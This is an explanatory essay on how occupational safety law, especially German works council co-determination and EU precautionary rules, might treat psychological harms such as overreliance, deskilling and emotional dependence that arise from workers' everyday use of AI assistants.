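# How Much Evidence the Law Requires Before Regulating Psychological Harm from Everyday AI Use

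## What is a psychosocial hazard, and which effects of AI use might be one?

Occupational health and safety law requires employers to protect workers from the dangers of their work. It first covered physical dangers such as machinery, chemicals and falls, but in many countries it now also covers dangers to mental health such as overload, bullying and isolation. AI assistants are spreading into ordinary work, which raises the question of whether some of their effects are also dangers to mental health. People who use them daily may come to trust them too much, lose skills they no longer practise, or grow emotionally attached to them. Whether the law can respond depends on its evidentiary thresholds, the kind and amount of evidence required before a legal duty or power takes effect.

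### Hazard, risk and harm

In safety law, a hazard is a source of possible damage, risk is the likelihood of that damage combined with its severity, and harm is the damage itself. If claims handlers at an insurance office work under continual deadline pressure, the pressure is the hazard. The risk is the likelihood that they will develop, say, a sleep disorder or depression, combined with how serious those conditions are. If one of them does fall ill, the illness is the harm. Prevention law deals mainly with hazards and risks, so in principle an employer can be required to act before anyone falls ill.

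A psychosocial hazard is a feature of how an employer designs, organises or manages work that can damage mental or physical health, such as excessive workload or low control over one's tasks. Karimova (2026) notes in *AI Systems at Work*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, that writers often use "psychosocial risk" and "psychosocial hazard" interchangeably. Countries also share no common legal definition, according to EUROGIP's *Prevention of Psychosocial Risks at Work* (2026), a twelve-country survey by a French observatory of occupational risks. Belgium's statute, one of the stricter ones, covers the probability of psychological harm from elements of the work that the employer can influence and that "objectively pose a danger". An employer who supplies a chatbot has some influence over its use at work, so the dispute is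 over whether that use objectively poses a danger.

German law uses a different term. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to assess *psychische Belastung*, or psychological load, which covers all the influences of work on the mind, from time pressure to support from colleagues. The term is neutral. *Empfehlungen zur Umsetzung der Gefährdungsbeurteilung psychischer Belastung* (Beck, Berger and colleagues, 2017), official guidance written by people from public authorities, accident insurers, employers' bodies and a trade union, observes that work without any psychological load is no more conceivable or desirable than work without physical load. *Beanspruchung*, or strain, is the effect of load on a particular person, and it varies with that person's skills, health and ways of coping. Two claims handlers with the same queue have the same load, but one may find it stimulating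 and the other exhausting.

An employer assesses the load that work places on employees and not, as Beck and colleagues stress, their mental state. Misplaced trust, lost skill and attachment to a chatbot are changes in a person, so the hazard, if there is one, has to lie in the working arrangements that cause them. For example, an employer can assess whether a quota leaves no time to check the assistant's answers, or whether a remote job makes a chatbot easier to reach than any colleague.

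### How psychological health came under general safety duties

In Europe, psychological health came under employers' general duty without being mentioned in the law. The European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), 89/391, usually called the Framework Directive, requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". It does not contain the words "stress", "mental health" or "psychosocial", but it does require employers to adapt work to the individual, partly to relieve monotony, and to plan prevention across technology, work organisation and social relationships. Employers must also consult workers on how new technologies will affect their health, and train them when new technology is introduced. The European Union's legal database lists the directive as in force, in a version last consolidated in 2008.

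Karimova points out that the ILO's 1981 safety convention defined health at work as more than the absence of disease and included mental elements. According to EUROGIP, the European Commission, the EU's executive, interpreted the Framework Directive's principles in 2014 as applying to mental health too, so employers must assess risks to it. A narrower directive of 1990 had already required employers to check computer workstations for "problems of mental stress". The Framework Directive, however, contains no method for assessing psychosocial risks, and in 2017 the Commission concluded that their mixture of occupational and private causes "does not easily lend itself" to EU legislation. The European Parliament has called for a dedicated directive since 2022, but none is on the agenda.

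National legislatures have filled part of the gap. France wrote mental health into its Labour Code in 2002, Italy has required employers to assess work-related stress since 2010, and Germany added psychological load to its statutory risk assessment in 2013. Australia, Belgium, Denmark and Sweden also list the factors an employer must examine. Spain mentions psychosocial factors only in a 2021 law on remote work, and the core safety legislation of the United States does not mention them. Where a list exists, nobody has to argue about whether a factor on it deserves attention, so it matters whether the effects of AI use are listed.

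### Three effects of AI use and the recognised lists

Overreliance means accepting or acting on AI output more than its accuracy warrants, such as when a paralegal files case citations from an AI assistant without checking them. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because AI does the tasks that would have exercised it. Emotional dependence means feeling a strong need for an AI system's company or support that the user finds hard to control or that displaces other relationships.

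Deskilling is the effect of AI use that most closely matches a listed psychosocial hazard. The EU's safety agency, EU-OSHA, sorts psychosocial hazards into ten categories, and the one for job content includes underuse of skills. The German guidance includes tasks that are too hard or too easy for the employee's qualifications. The University of Melbourne's *Psychosocial and mental health*, a safety page for its staff, lists underused skills and few opportunities to develop new ones under low reward and recognition. Karimova lists deskilling itself as an AI-related risk to job content. But underuse of skills is somewhat different from deskilling, because a worker with underused skills can still do more than the job requires, while a deskilled worker may have lost that ability and may not have noticed, or may be content.

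The lists include conditions that can surround emotional dependence on AI, but none includes attachment to the tool itself. The conditions listed include isolation, too few social contacts and poor support from managers or colleagues, and the Melbourne page specifically mentions emotional support. A worker who confides in a chatbot because no colleague is available is therefore exposed to a recognised hazard, namely the lack of support from colleagues. Dependence appears only as a consequence. EUROGIP includes addiction to alcohol, tobacco or drugs among the possible results of stress and violence at work, and "increased dependence on technology" among the results of a culture in which remote workers are always on call.

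Overreliance fits worst. The nearest entries concern faults in equipment. The German list has unsuitable tools and inadequate software design, and Karimova includes the danger to workers from inaccurate information produced by AI systems. But a person can also overrely on a very good system, perhaps more easily, since a tool that is nearly always right gives its user little practice in spotting its errors. Karimova's table of risks mentions trust only as something workers lose under digital surveillance. The immediate result of overreliance is a bad decision, which may hurt a client or a patient rather than the worker. To count as a psychosocial hazard at all, overreliance would have to damage the worker's own health, for instance through the distress of answering for the error.

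A factor that is missing from a list may still be a psychosocial hazard. Beck and colleagues state that their catalogue is not exhaustive and that other factors may be relevant in a given job. Lists also grow over time. For example, an Australian code of practice from 2024 treats intrusive surveillance as a workplace hazard, which covers much AI-based monitoring. But someone must first make the case that an unlisted factor is a hazard.

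That surveillance belongs to algorithmic management, in which software allocates, monitors or evaluates work, and it needs to be kept separate from the three effects. Much of the legal writing on AI and workers' health is about such systems. Karimova, for example, covers robots, algorithmic management and smart monitoring, but not chat assistants. The evidence she gathers includes two surveys. In an OECD survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six high-income countries, 74 per cent said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. In an American survey of 1,273 workers, 46 per cent of those whose productivity was constantly monitored electronically agreed that they worked too fast, against 15 per cent of those never monitored. Constantly monitored jobs may be fast-paced anyway, so the gap does not prove that monitoring caused the haste. Even so, pace of work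 is a long-recognised hazard, and the law can treat the software as a new source of it. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work does this by requiring platforms with employees to assess how their algorithms affect psychosocial risks. Little of that applies to an employee who asks a chatbot for a first draft, because the software gives no orders and any damage comes about through the user's own habits.

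### What makes a harm diffuse

A harm is diffuse when it is small or uncertain for each person, spread over many people, slow to appear and hard to trace to one cause. Such a harm is hard to detect partly because a single workplace has too few people to reveal it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 100 office workers develop some complaint in a given year and that a new tool raises the figure to 11. A firm with 50 employees would expect 5 cases without the tool and 5.5 with it, but could not detect the difference because chance alone would commonly move the count by two in either direction. Among ten million users, the same increase would mean 100,000 extra cases a year.

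Established psychosocial hazards have the same property, but the law still covers them. UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment are causing hundreds of thousands of early* (2026) reported an ILO estimate that more than 840,000 people a year die from conditions linked to such risks. The ILO calculated this figure rather than counting individual deaths. Sylhet Mirror's *Over 840,000 die annually from work-related psychosocial risks* (2026) explained that the ILO took data on how common five factors are (job strain, an imbalance between effort and reward, job insecurity, long hours and bullying) and applied them to global figures on death and illness. Such a calculation needs a measurable exposure and a known link between that exposure and disease. The five factors do not include overreliance, deskilling or emotional dependence.

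Psychological harm from AI use can be harder to attribute to an employer than harm from long working hours, because a person may use the same chatbot at the office and at home.

### Four legal questions

The amount of evidence the law requires depends on the decision, and an employer's duty to assess a hazard requires the least. Under the European Union's Framework Directive, every employer must evaluate the risks to workers' health, including those from the choice of work equipment, even if no one has been harmed yet. Suspicion is enough for one provision, which requires employers who bring in outside safety services to tell them about factors "known to affect, or suspected of affecting" health. In Germany, new machinery, a cluster of complaints or new findings in ergonomics can each be a reason to revise an assessment. Karimova cites researchers who object that AI risks emerge during use,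 while the existing instruments are based on the assumption that designers can deal with everything in advance. This criticism seems too harsh if applied to the employer's duty, since the directive also requires employers to stay alert to changing circumstances and adjust their measures. The more likely failure is that an employer who has never heard of overreliance will not look for it.

Employers must act once an assessment shows that measures are necessary, but the law is often vague about when that is. Beck and colleagues note that, for many kinds of psychological load, German law sets no limit more specific than the general requirement to protect health. They suggest deciding whether measures are needed by using thresholds built into an assessment instrument, comparing similar workplaces, or holding a workshop of staff, managers and specialists. German law also has the test of a "concrete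 hazard", meaning one whose nature and extent at a particular workplace are undisputed or follow from a risk assessment. In Italy, employers must first review warning signs such as accidents, absences, staff turnover and complaints, along with the content and context of the work. They then correct any problems, and study workers' own perceptions, for example through questionnaires or interviews, only if the corrections fail. These warning signs are better suited to detecting burnout than deskilling, because an employee who can no longer write a report unaided has no particular reason to call in sick or complain.

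Prohibition is a third matter, because an authority that stops a practice overrides the employer's judgement. The European Union's directive requires states to supervise employers and lets workers appeal to the authority if they find protection inadequate, but it leaves the conditions for a ban to national law. Its strongest language concerns "serious and imminent danger", during which employers must not normally ask people to resume work. A skill that fades over two years is unlikely to meet that description. Legislatures can also ban a practice everywhere in advance, as the EU's AI Act does with systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical and safety uses. An inspector then does not need to prove danger at a given workplace. Some laws adopt a precautionary standard, which allows or requires action while scientists are still uncertain whether a risk exists or how large it is.

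Compensation is for an injury that one person has already suffered. A claimant will usually need a recognised illness or injury and proof, to the national scheme's standard, that work caused it. In some countries, depression and burnout can qualify as occupational diseases or accidents at work. EUROGIP reports that about 29,000 of the workplace accidents recognised in France in 2024, just over 5 per cent of the total, involved a mental health condition or a context of psychosocial risk. Population statistics are limited evidence of what caused one person's illness. In the invented example, 11 of every 100 users fall ill and 10 of them would have done so anyway, so the chance that the tool caused any particular case is about one in eleven. A court would probably reject all eleven claims, even if the same figures gave every employer who uses the tool good reason to assess it.

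## When does German law treat a psychological hazard as concrete?

On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court decided whether a works council could stop a company's employees from using ChatGPT (case 24 BVGa 1/24). A works council is the elected body that represents employees in a German workplace, and on certain subjects it has a right of co-determination, which means the employer needs its agreement before acting. The council lost, partly because the court could identify no concrete threat to the employees' mental health.

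### The Hamburg ruling

The employer was a global manufacturer of medical technology, according to a case note by Fingerle and Schubert (2024). It allowed employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work but did not require them to. Those who did had to open a private account and pay for it themselves. The company installed nothing on its computers and did not know who had an account, when they used it or what they typed into it. Its intranet guidelines encouraged employees to use generative AI. On 18 December 2023 the works council emailed the employer to demand that it take down the guidelines and block the tools until the two sides had concluded an agreement on AI. The council then applied for an interim injunction.

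It relied on three subjects of co-determination in section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, namely employees' conduct, technical monitoring and health protection. The court rejected the conduct argument because the employer had only offered a new work tool on certain conditions, as the law firm Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024) explains. Co-determination covers rules of order in the workplace, but not instructions about how to do the work. The monitoring argument failed because the employer had no access to the private accounts.

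The Employment Law Worldview blog post *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* reports that the mere possibility of psychological stress did not give the council a right of co-determination on health protection. According to Fingerle and Schubert, this was because the council had submitted no information about a specific risk to employees from the use of AI. Because the court had no evidence about chatbots and mental health to weigh, and ruled only at first instance in interim proceedings, its decision is poor evidence that chatbots are harmless. It does show that a council's claim can fail if it asserts a psychological hazard without establishing one.

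English accounts of the case use both "concrete threat" and "specific risk" for what was missing. German law distinguishes *Gefahr* (danger) from *Gefährdung* (hazard), and a danger is harder to show. A council with no evidence fails either test, but one with some evidence would need to know which test applies.

### A concrete hazard is enough

The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) settled that question in *Mitbestimmung beim Gesundheitsschutz* (2017), 1 ABR 25/15, a dispute about shop work. A textile retailer and the works council of one of its branches had referred "all topics" of health protection to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members chosen by the employer and the council, plus an impartial chair. On subjects of co-determination, such a board's ruling replaces the agreement that the two sides failed to reach. In January 2014 the board imposed a list of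 "acute" measures, including a limit of four hours of standing work per shift, a temperature range of 19 to 26 degrees for work in the shop windows, and a silent ringing function on the telephones at the tills.

The employer objected that its shop posed no immediate dangers to health. The council answered that a mere hazard was enough and that the board had found such hazards. The court agreed that no danger was needed, but it still struck down the whole ruling.

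Section 3 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act imposes a very broad duty on employers to take the "necessary" protective measures. In the 1990s the court held that co-determination under two other broad safety clauses began only with a concrete danger to health (*konkrete Gesundheitsgefahr*). It feared that giving works councils a say under every general clause would leave no room for the Works Constitution Act's provisions on voluntary health agreements and on certain narrower demands by the council. In 2017 the court declined to extend this strict test to section 3 and abandoned a 2012 decision insofar as that decision implied otherwise.

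Section 3 requires a concrete hazard (*konkrete Gefährdung*). The court derived this from the word "necessary", which also appears in section 5, the provision on risk assessment. An employer cannot choose a suitable measure, or check later whether it has worked, without knowing how the work might harm people. The duty to take measures therefore begins only when the hazard is already known or a risk assessment has established it. Later decisions specified that the hazard's nature and extent must also be established.

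Suppose a shop assistant stands at a till for seven hours a day. Back trouble may follow in ten years or never, but an assessment can record the hours, the number of people affected and the likely consequences, so the hazard can be concrete. By contrast, a heavy shelf coming away from the wall above the till is a danger. The psychological effects of AI will rarely be dangers of that kind. If the stricter test applied, the council might have a say about the shelf but not about the standing.

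"Concrete" therefore refers to how well the hazard has been identified at a particular workplace. A hazard can be concrete even if it is not serious and no one has fallen ill. None of the Federal Labour Court decisions discussed here sets a minimum likelihood or severity of harm.

The retailer's council lost because nobody had established the hazards in the required way. The Act places the duty to assess on the employer and on those responsible for the business on the employer's behalf, and the court held that nobody can delegate this duty to a conciliation board. The board could not replace the missing assessment with its own findings, so the council's offer to prove that the board had examined the hazards was irrelevant. Calling the measures "acute" did not help the council either, because co-determination on health concerns prevention, while urgent orders are a matter for the public authorities.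 The instruction to settle "all topics" was also too vague to give the board any power to rule.

### Eight years of reports on overworked doctors

The Hamburg council offered no evidence, but a council with a great deal of evidence can also fail. *Mitbestimmung des Betriebsrats beim Arbeits- und Gesundheitsschutz* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2021, 1 ABR 25/20) concerned doctors who treated children and newborns at a hospital. In 2009 a firm surveyed them for the employer, using questionnaires and interviews. When asked whether their amount of work was appropriate, the doctors gave an average score of 1.5. The firm classed any score below 2.5 as "strongly negative" and a potential source of stress. In 2010 an expert concluded that such negative scores did indicate a health hazard.

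The two sides agreed on measures in 2011, but in 2013 the council's representatives asked for the number of posts to be recalculated and did not get this. The matter went to a conciliation board, which obtained further reports. In July 2018, after about 30 sittings, the board ordered the hospital to employ one full-time doctor for every 3.07 beds in general paediatrics and one for every 1.5 beds in intensive and newborn care, with at least six full-time doctors in each area.

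The employer challenged the order and won at first instance. The council won on appeal, but in December 2021 the Federal Labour Court decided for the employer. The court examined each document and found that none was a valid risk assessment.

| Document | Commissioned by | Why it did not establish a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of the doctors, 2009 | Employer | No agreement that the firm should rate the likelihood and severity of harm and the urgency of action; a later agreement required a closer analysis; out of date by 2018 |
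| Expert opinion, 2010 | Conciliation board | The expert judged the survey's data and methods, not the doctors' working conditions |
| Report based on observation and interviews, 2015 | Conciliation board | No agreement that the expert should rate risk and urgency |
| Analysis of existing surveys, 2016 | Conciliation board | No agreed rules for an assessment |
| Report after two workshops, 2017 | Employer | The expert's task was only to hold workshops; no agreed rules for an assessment |

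When the two sides dispute whether a psychological hazard exists, they must follow a fixed order. They first agree on how to assess the work, or a conciliation board decides for them. The employer then carries out the assessment. The two sides negotiate measures only if the assessment shows that measures are necessary, and a board decides if they cannot agree. A board may call in experts to learn about assessment methods or about measures against an already established hazard. It may not use them to find out whether a hazard exists, which is what the board at the hospital had done.

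The court's only substantive objection was to the age of the 2009 survey. Since then, the two sides had introduced measures, the hospital had divided the department, and the number of doctors had risen from the equivalent of about 18 full-time posts in 2015 to almost 23 in 2017. The court did not criticise the questionnaire or the observations as bad science, and it did not find that the doctors were unharmed or that their workload was acceptable. It also did not declare staffing ratios unlawful as a health measure. In a 2019 decision about nurses, it had rejected the view that health co-determination can never extend to staffing rules.

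The court reasons that agreeing on the method in advance prevents disputes about it afterwards. This argument has some merit, because a score of 1.5 does not by itself show how likely illness is or whether the employer must hire, and two sides who already know the score will tend to favour the reading that suits them. The problem would be worse for emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill, for which employers have no customary scale. But the rule may seem excessively formal, since a hospital with five documents about its doctors' workload knew more about the problem than most employers do. It also means that a court can disregard relevant findings because of a gap in an agreement the parties signed years before.

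### How much less a say in the assessment requires

A works council needs far less evidence to influence how the employer looks for hazards. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Einigungsstellenspruch* (13 August 2019, 1 ABR 6/18) concerned a manufacturer of brake linings. Section 5 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires an assessment but leaves the employer some freedom in how to do it, and the council has a right of co-determination over how the employer uses that freedom. It also has a say in how the employer documents the results.

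At this stage, nobody has to name or prove a hazard. The manufacturer's council had complained that the conciliation board's rules for the assessment did not specify which hazards the employer should examine. The court replied that a board cannot and need not list them, even as examples, because the Act's concept of a hazard is broad and employers must look for all conceivable ones. It abandoned its 2004 position that the board should identify possible hazards and their causes. The board also does not have to prescribe a separate method for each hazard, because that would mean anticipating the results.

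Three months later, in another decision titled *Einigungsstellenspruch* (2019), 1 ABR 22/18, the Bundesarbeitsgericht applied this to a dispute over psychological load at a specialist clinic for spines and joints, where a board had fixed the number of nurses for each shift. The court held that if the two sides disagree about whether psychological load endangers employees, they must first agree on the rules for assessing it. An employer therefore cannot avoid discussing methods by denying the hazard, although in Hamburg the same denial was enough to defeat a demand for a ban.

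German law therefore sets two evidentiary thresholds. A works council has a say in protective measures only if the hazard is concrete, but it has a say in the assessment method whenever the employer has a duty to assess and some choice about how. If a council believes that a sales team is losing its ability to write offers without AI, it can ask for a method that would detect this without needing a study that shows any loss.

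However, the two sides' agreement must be quite detailed. They have to decide which jobs are similar enough for one assessment to cover them all, and which methods will reveal a hazard and its degree. They must also agree on how to determine whether protective measures are necessary in principle and how urgent they are, when the employer will repeat the assessment, and how it will document the results. At the spine clinic, the employer and the council had agreed in 2014 on an expert and on his method, which was to observe and interview the nurses. His report still did not count, because they had not specified whether he was to look only for psychological hazards or also for physical ones, and had not asked him to rate the risk or the urgency of action.

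The Bundesarbeitsgericht added that a conciliation board appointed to design the assessment cannot also decide in advance on the measures that might follow. The court objected to appointing a board *ins Blaue hinein* (roughly "on the off chance") to decide on measures before anyone has established a hazard and negotiated about it.

The brake manufacturer's rules show how easily an assessment made for machines can miss psychological load. The board had adopted a risk matrix that combined four grades of damage, from insignificant to catastrophic, with six grades of likelihood, from unimaginable to frequent. A low, medium or high risk made action unnecessary, advisable or urgent, respectively. For psychological load, a separate spreadsheet tool from Heidelberg University flagged "critical combinations" of two kinds of load, such as high time pressure and little control. But the rules did not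 explain how to enter a critical combination in the matrix. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held that this gave the employer too much discretion over psychological load, and declared the provision invalid.

The choice of scale could determine whether an assessment ever identifies AI's effects as a risk. The manufacturer's matrix graded accidents by the severity of the injury and long-term damage by the severity of the illness. An employee who can no longer draft a contract without help has neither an injury nor an illness, so the matrix would probably rate the damage as insignificant, however many employees were affected. A tool that rates working conditions would be more likely to capture the problem, because it could record that the job no longer gives people any practice. A council can argue for such a tool at the lower threshold, before there is evidence of harm. If it does not, the assessment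 may later find no hazard only because the scale doesn't measure this kind of harm.

### Is the test circular?

An employer must take measures only against a concrete hazard, and a disputed hazard becomes concrete only through a risk assessment, which the employer carries out. One could therefore object that an employer who never looks for psychological hazards never has to do anything about them.

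The law avoids this circularity because the employer must assess risks whether or not a hazard has been established, and the works council has an enforceable say in the method. If the employer refuses to agree on a method, a conciliation board can impose one, and the employer must carry out the board's ruling if it is valid. The agreed criteria then limit what the employer can do with the results, which is why the court did not accept the gap in the brake manufacturer's matrix. The two sides can also negotiate measures straight away if the employer accepts that a hazard exists.

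The Bundesarbeitsgericht held that employers must repeat even a reassuring assessment at regular intervals, whether or not anything particular has happened, because work processes change and the science of work advances. The manufacturer's rules had provided for a new assessment after major changes, including the introduction of new technology, and for a yearly check on whether one was needed. The court found this too vague and wanted a definite interval.

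The objection is more convincing as a description of practice. The court stressed that the employer carries out the assessment alone, not jointly with the council, so the party that would have to pay for the measures also looks for the reasons to take them. The four decisions do not settle what a council can do if the employer follows the agreed procedure and reports finding nothing. Public authorities can order measures, but someone has to alert them to the problem. In a workplace without a council, nobody has a right of co-determination to enforce, so employees depend on the employer's diligence or on the authorities.

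The procedure can also take many years. The brake manufacturer's board was set up in December 2008 and produced its rules in September 2016, after 16 sittings. The rules were invalid, in part because the chair had sent them out without their five annexes. The dispute at the spine clinic lasted from 2013 to 2019, and the hospital doctors waited from the 2009 survey to the 2021 judgment. None of these disputes produced a ruling that survived. Cases that reach the highest labour court are not typical, since employers and councils that agree have no reason to go there. But an AI assistant may change greatly in a year, so a ten-year procedure could end with an assessment of a product that nobody uses any more.

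So the test is not circular in law, but an employer determined to resist can delay protective measures for years. Starting the process takes little evidence. The difficulty is agreeing on a complete procedure and getting the employer to carry it out.

### How the Hamburg case might go today

A works council that wanted to bring a case like the Hamburg one in late 2026 could at least produce an expert report. *Auswirkungen von Künstlicher Intelligenz auf psychische Belastung in der Arbeitswelt* (Langer and Kluge, 2026) reviews research on AI and psychological load, concentrating on office and service work since the arrival of ChatGPT. Langer and Kluge, both professors of work and organisational psychology, wrote it for the VBG, a statutory accident insurer whose members include banks, insurance companies and temporary employment agencies.

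Their main finding is that AI can be a resource and a burden at the same time, on almost every dimension of work. It can increase people's productivity, autonomy and skills, but it can also overwhelm them, take away control and erode their skills. The outcome depends largely on how an AI system is designed and used and how the organisation introduces it. The critical conditions they list include unrealistic expectations, more intense work where people had hoped for relief, the loss of social ties, and worries about jobs and professional identity. It helps when people have adequate time, training and skill in using AI. They also cite an OECD survey in finance and manufacturing in which four out of five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and three out of five said they enjoyed their work more.

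Several of their points apply to the three effects that the Hamburg council might have raised. They warn that short-term relief can lead to long-term deskilling and overload, and that less dependence on colleagues can weaken cohesion. They advise employers to help people avoid becoming dependent on AI systems and trusting them too much, and to monitor relationships at work. They also list widespread informal use among the features that distinguish current AI from earlier automation. Private accounts with no company oversight, as in Hamburg, nearly fit that description.

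Even with the report, the council would probably not have won its ban. The report concerns office work in general, whereas a concrete hazard has to exist at a particular workplace. The studies in the hospital case examined the doctors concerned, but they were not enough because they were not part of an agreed assessment. A general review conducted outside the company would be weaker evidence. The report's findings are also mixed, so the employer could cite them too. And a ban is a protective measure, which comes after the assessment.

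Langer and Kluge think it may be sensible to prohibit AI for some tasks, such as those involving sensitive data. They do not recommend a general ban, which they think causes frustration and drives people to use AI informally. An employer could quote this advice against the Hamburg council's original demand, but not easily against a demand to examine how employees use the tools.

That demand would have a much better chance. Langer and Kluge recommend adapting the assessment of psychological load to AI, and a council does not have to prove a hazard to have a say in how this is done. It could ask for the assessment to include questions about time to check AI output, practice in the core tasks of the profession and contact with colleagues. If the employer denied that any of this was a problem, that disagreement would be a reason to settle the method of assessment. The council could draw on the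 report for topics and arguments.

The Hamburg employer might reply that employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and through private accounts, so any effects were their own affair. This is a serious argument, because an employer is responsible for hazards that come from work. But the Hamburg court described ChatGPT as a new work tool that the employer had made available on certain conditions. That description weakened the council's case on the question of conduct, but it might help the council under safety law, since the Framework Directive's duty to assess risks extends to the choice of work equipment. The employer's ignorance of who used ChatGPT and for what showed that it was not monitoring anyone. That ignorance could also become a problem, because a risk assessment would have to establish at least in general terms how people worked with the tool, perhaps through an anonymous survey.

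The council would have other ways to gain influence. Employment Law Worldview notes that the Hamburg court pointed to section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, which requires an employer to inform the council about planned AI systems and consult it. This right does not allow the council to block the decision. The Act also lets a council call in an expert whenever it has to assess AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (Zöllner, 2024) compares this rule with the law for public offices. The federal law on staff representation in those offices has no special provisions on AI, and some observers have called for amendments. As the hospital case shows, the expert's opinion would not count as a risk assessment, but it could help the council propose a method that a court would accept.

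The case might go differently if the employer provided company accounts. Loschelder warns that AI providers then often let employers evaluate how employees use the system, citing Microsoft's Copilot as an example. The council would then have a right of co-determination over technical monitoring, and could use it to also negotiate training or limits on AI use without having to show that anyone's mental health was at risk. Rules on surveillance may therefore give employees some protection from the psychological effects of AI.

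Software updates create a further difficulty, which Langer and Kluge raise but do not resolve. A software change requires a new assessment if it changes the working conditions, and AI systems change often. Firms therefore need to decide when an update is a "substantial change" and how to organise a practicable reassessment. The fixed intervals that the Federal Labour Court insists on would partly solve this problem. If the two sides agreed to reassess AI-supported work every six months, for example, they would not have to argue about each update, though a major change in between could still require an earlier assessment.

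Langer and Kluge end with seven gaps in the research:

- Researchers lack validated questionnaires that measure AI as both a burden and a resource.
- They do not know well enough for whom, and under what conditions, AI is one or the other. Older employees might value it for preserving knowledge but suffer from the pace of change, while younger ones might welcome the help but fear for their future.
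- There are too few studies that follow people over time, including studies of how they lose and gain skills. Many findings so far may reflect the novelty of AI, so the authors propose a panel of employees who would answer the same questions at regular intervals.
- Nobody has systematically collected examples of organisations that have introduced AI well, for instance without deskilling their staff.
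- Comparisons between occupations, industries and sizes of firm are missing.
- It is unclear how the introduction of AI differs from other organisational changes and how employers should manage it.
- Basic questions about skills remain open, including which human abilities are worth preserving and for what purpose.

The lack of validated questionnaires and long-term studies matters most for the legal test. A risk assessment has to rate the likelihood and severity of harm, and for slow effects both ratings depend on knowing what happens to people over several years. Without long-term studies, assessors can describe a working arrangement precisely, such as trainees letting an AI assistant write all their first drafts, but have little basis for estimating its consequences.

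Employers still have to assess AI use now, despite these gaps. None of the four decisions requires a scientifically validated instrument for a valid assessment. The hospital survey failed even though an expert had confirmed that its questionnaire met the requirements for an in-depth screening. A simpler questionnaire might have succeeded if the two sides had agreed on it and on how to rate the answers. But without research on what a given score means for health, an employer and a council will find it harder to agree on what score should trigger action. If they cannot agree, the conciliation board will have to choose a threshold with no better evidence.

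## How little evidence can justify a precaution?

Environmental and food regulators, like a German conciliation board without research to guide it, often have to decide when to act on incomplete evidence. Many appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its simplest form lets authorities act against a threat before science has proved it. Versions of the principle differ greatly in how much evidence they require, and critics argue that the strictest versions forbid every option, including doing nothing.

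### Prevention and precaution

Prevention deals with a known hazard and precaution with an uncertain one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators long disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection, and by the time scientists did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. An early limit on asbestos dust would have been a precaution. Removing asbestos from a school today is prevention, because asbestos is known to make people ill, even though nobody knows which pupils it would affect.

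The German test of a concrete hazard is preventive rather than precautionary, because it requires someone to establish the hazard first. It suits time pressure or bullying, whose effects researchers have long studied, but it suits AI assistants less well because there are few long-term studies of their effects.

### Three parts of the principle

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises the philosopher Neil Manson's 2002 argument that every version of the principle has the same structure. A damage condition describes the feared effect, and a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the causal link between the activity and that effect. If both conditions hold, the principle recommends a remedy, which may range from funding research to a ban.

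Changing any of these parts produces a different rule. One rule might require employers to ban AI drafting tools if there is any possibility that trainees will lose a skill, a standard that would also ban spell-checkers. Another might require them to schedule some unaided practice if several sound studies had found a loss of skill. Turner and Hartzell add that a remedy can mean avoiding the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its extent, or arranging in advance to repair it. For deskilling, repair might be a retraining budget.

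Manson criticized a version of the precautionary principle that he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The usual reply is that God might instead punish people who believe out of self-interest. Similarly, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, so the mere possibility of catastrophe is not enough to decide whether to take the precaution.

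Turner and Hartzell show that the obvious repair, raising the amount of evidence the knowledge condition requires, would make the precautionary principle apply less often in cases of real scientific uncertainty, which are the cases it was meant for. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) also observes that interpretations of the principle differ mainly in how much uncertainty can prompt authorities to act.

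### What Rio, the Commission and the Pfizer judgment require

Three influential texts set different conditions for taking precautions. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration comes from a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives guidelines for European policy. The Pfizer judgment (T-13/99) is a 2002 decision of the European Court of First Instance, now called the General Court.

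| Text | Feared damage | Knowledge needed | Scientific assessment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, without full scientific certainty | None specified | Cost-effective measures |
| Commission communication | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | Reasonable grounds for concern | As complete as possible, stating the uncertainty at each stage | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion to the chosen level of protection |
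| Pfizer judgment | Harm to human health | A real risk, with scientific support but without proof | As thorough as possible, by independent experts | A ban, which the court upheld |

Rio Principle 15 bars states from citing the lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Turner and Hartzell point out that a government can still comply while doing nothing, as long as it gives some other reason. The Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up at a meeting in 1998, goes much further. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even a minor one, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

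The Commission's communication is more specific about science. Before acting, authorities should identify the possible harm and then try to complete all four steps of a risk assessment. For a firm whose trainees let an AI assistant write every first draft, the steps might look like this:

1. Identify the hazard, here the loss of practice in drafting.
2. Characterise it, by asking how much lost practice leads to how much lost skill.
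3. Estimate the exposure, meaning how many trainees work this way and how often.
4. Combine the results into a judgement of how likely and how severe the harm is.

The second step would probably fail for lack of data. According to the Commission, a lack of data, proof of cause and effect, or an estimate of probability does not justify inaction. Authorities should even take account of the views of a credible minority of scientists.

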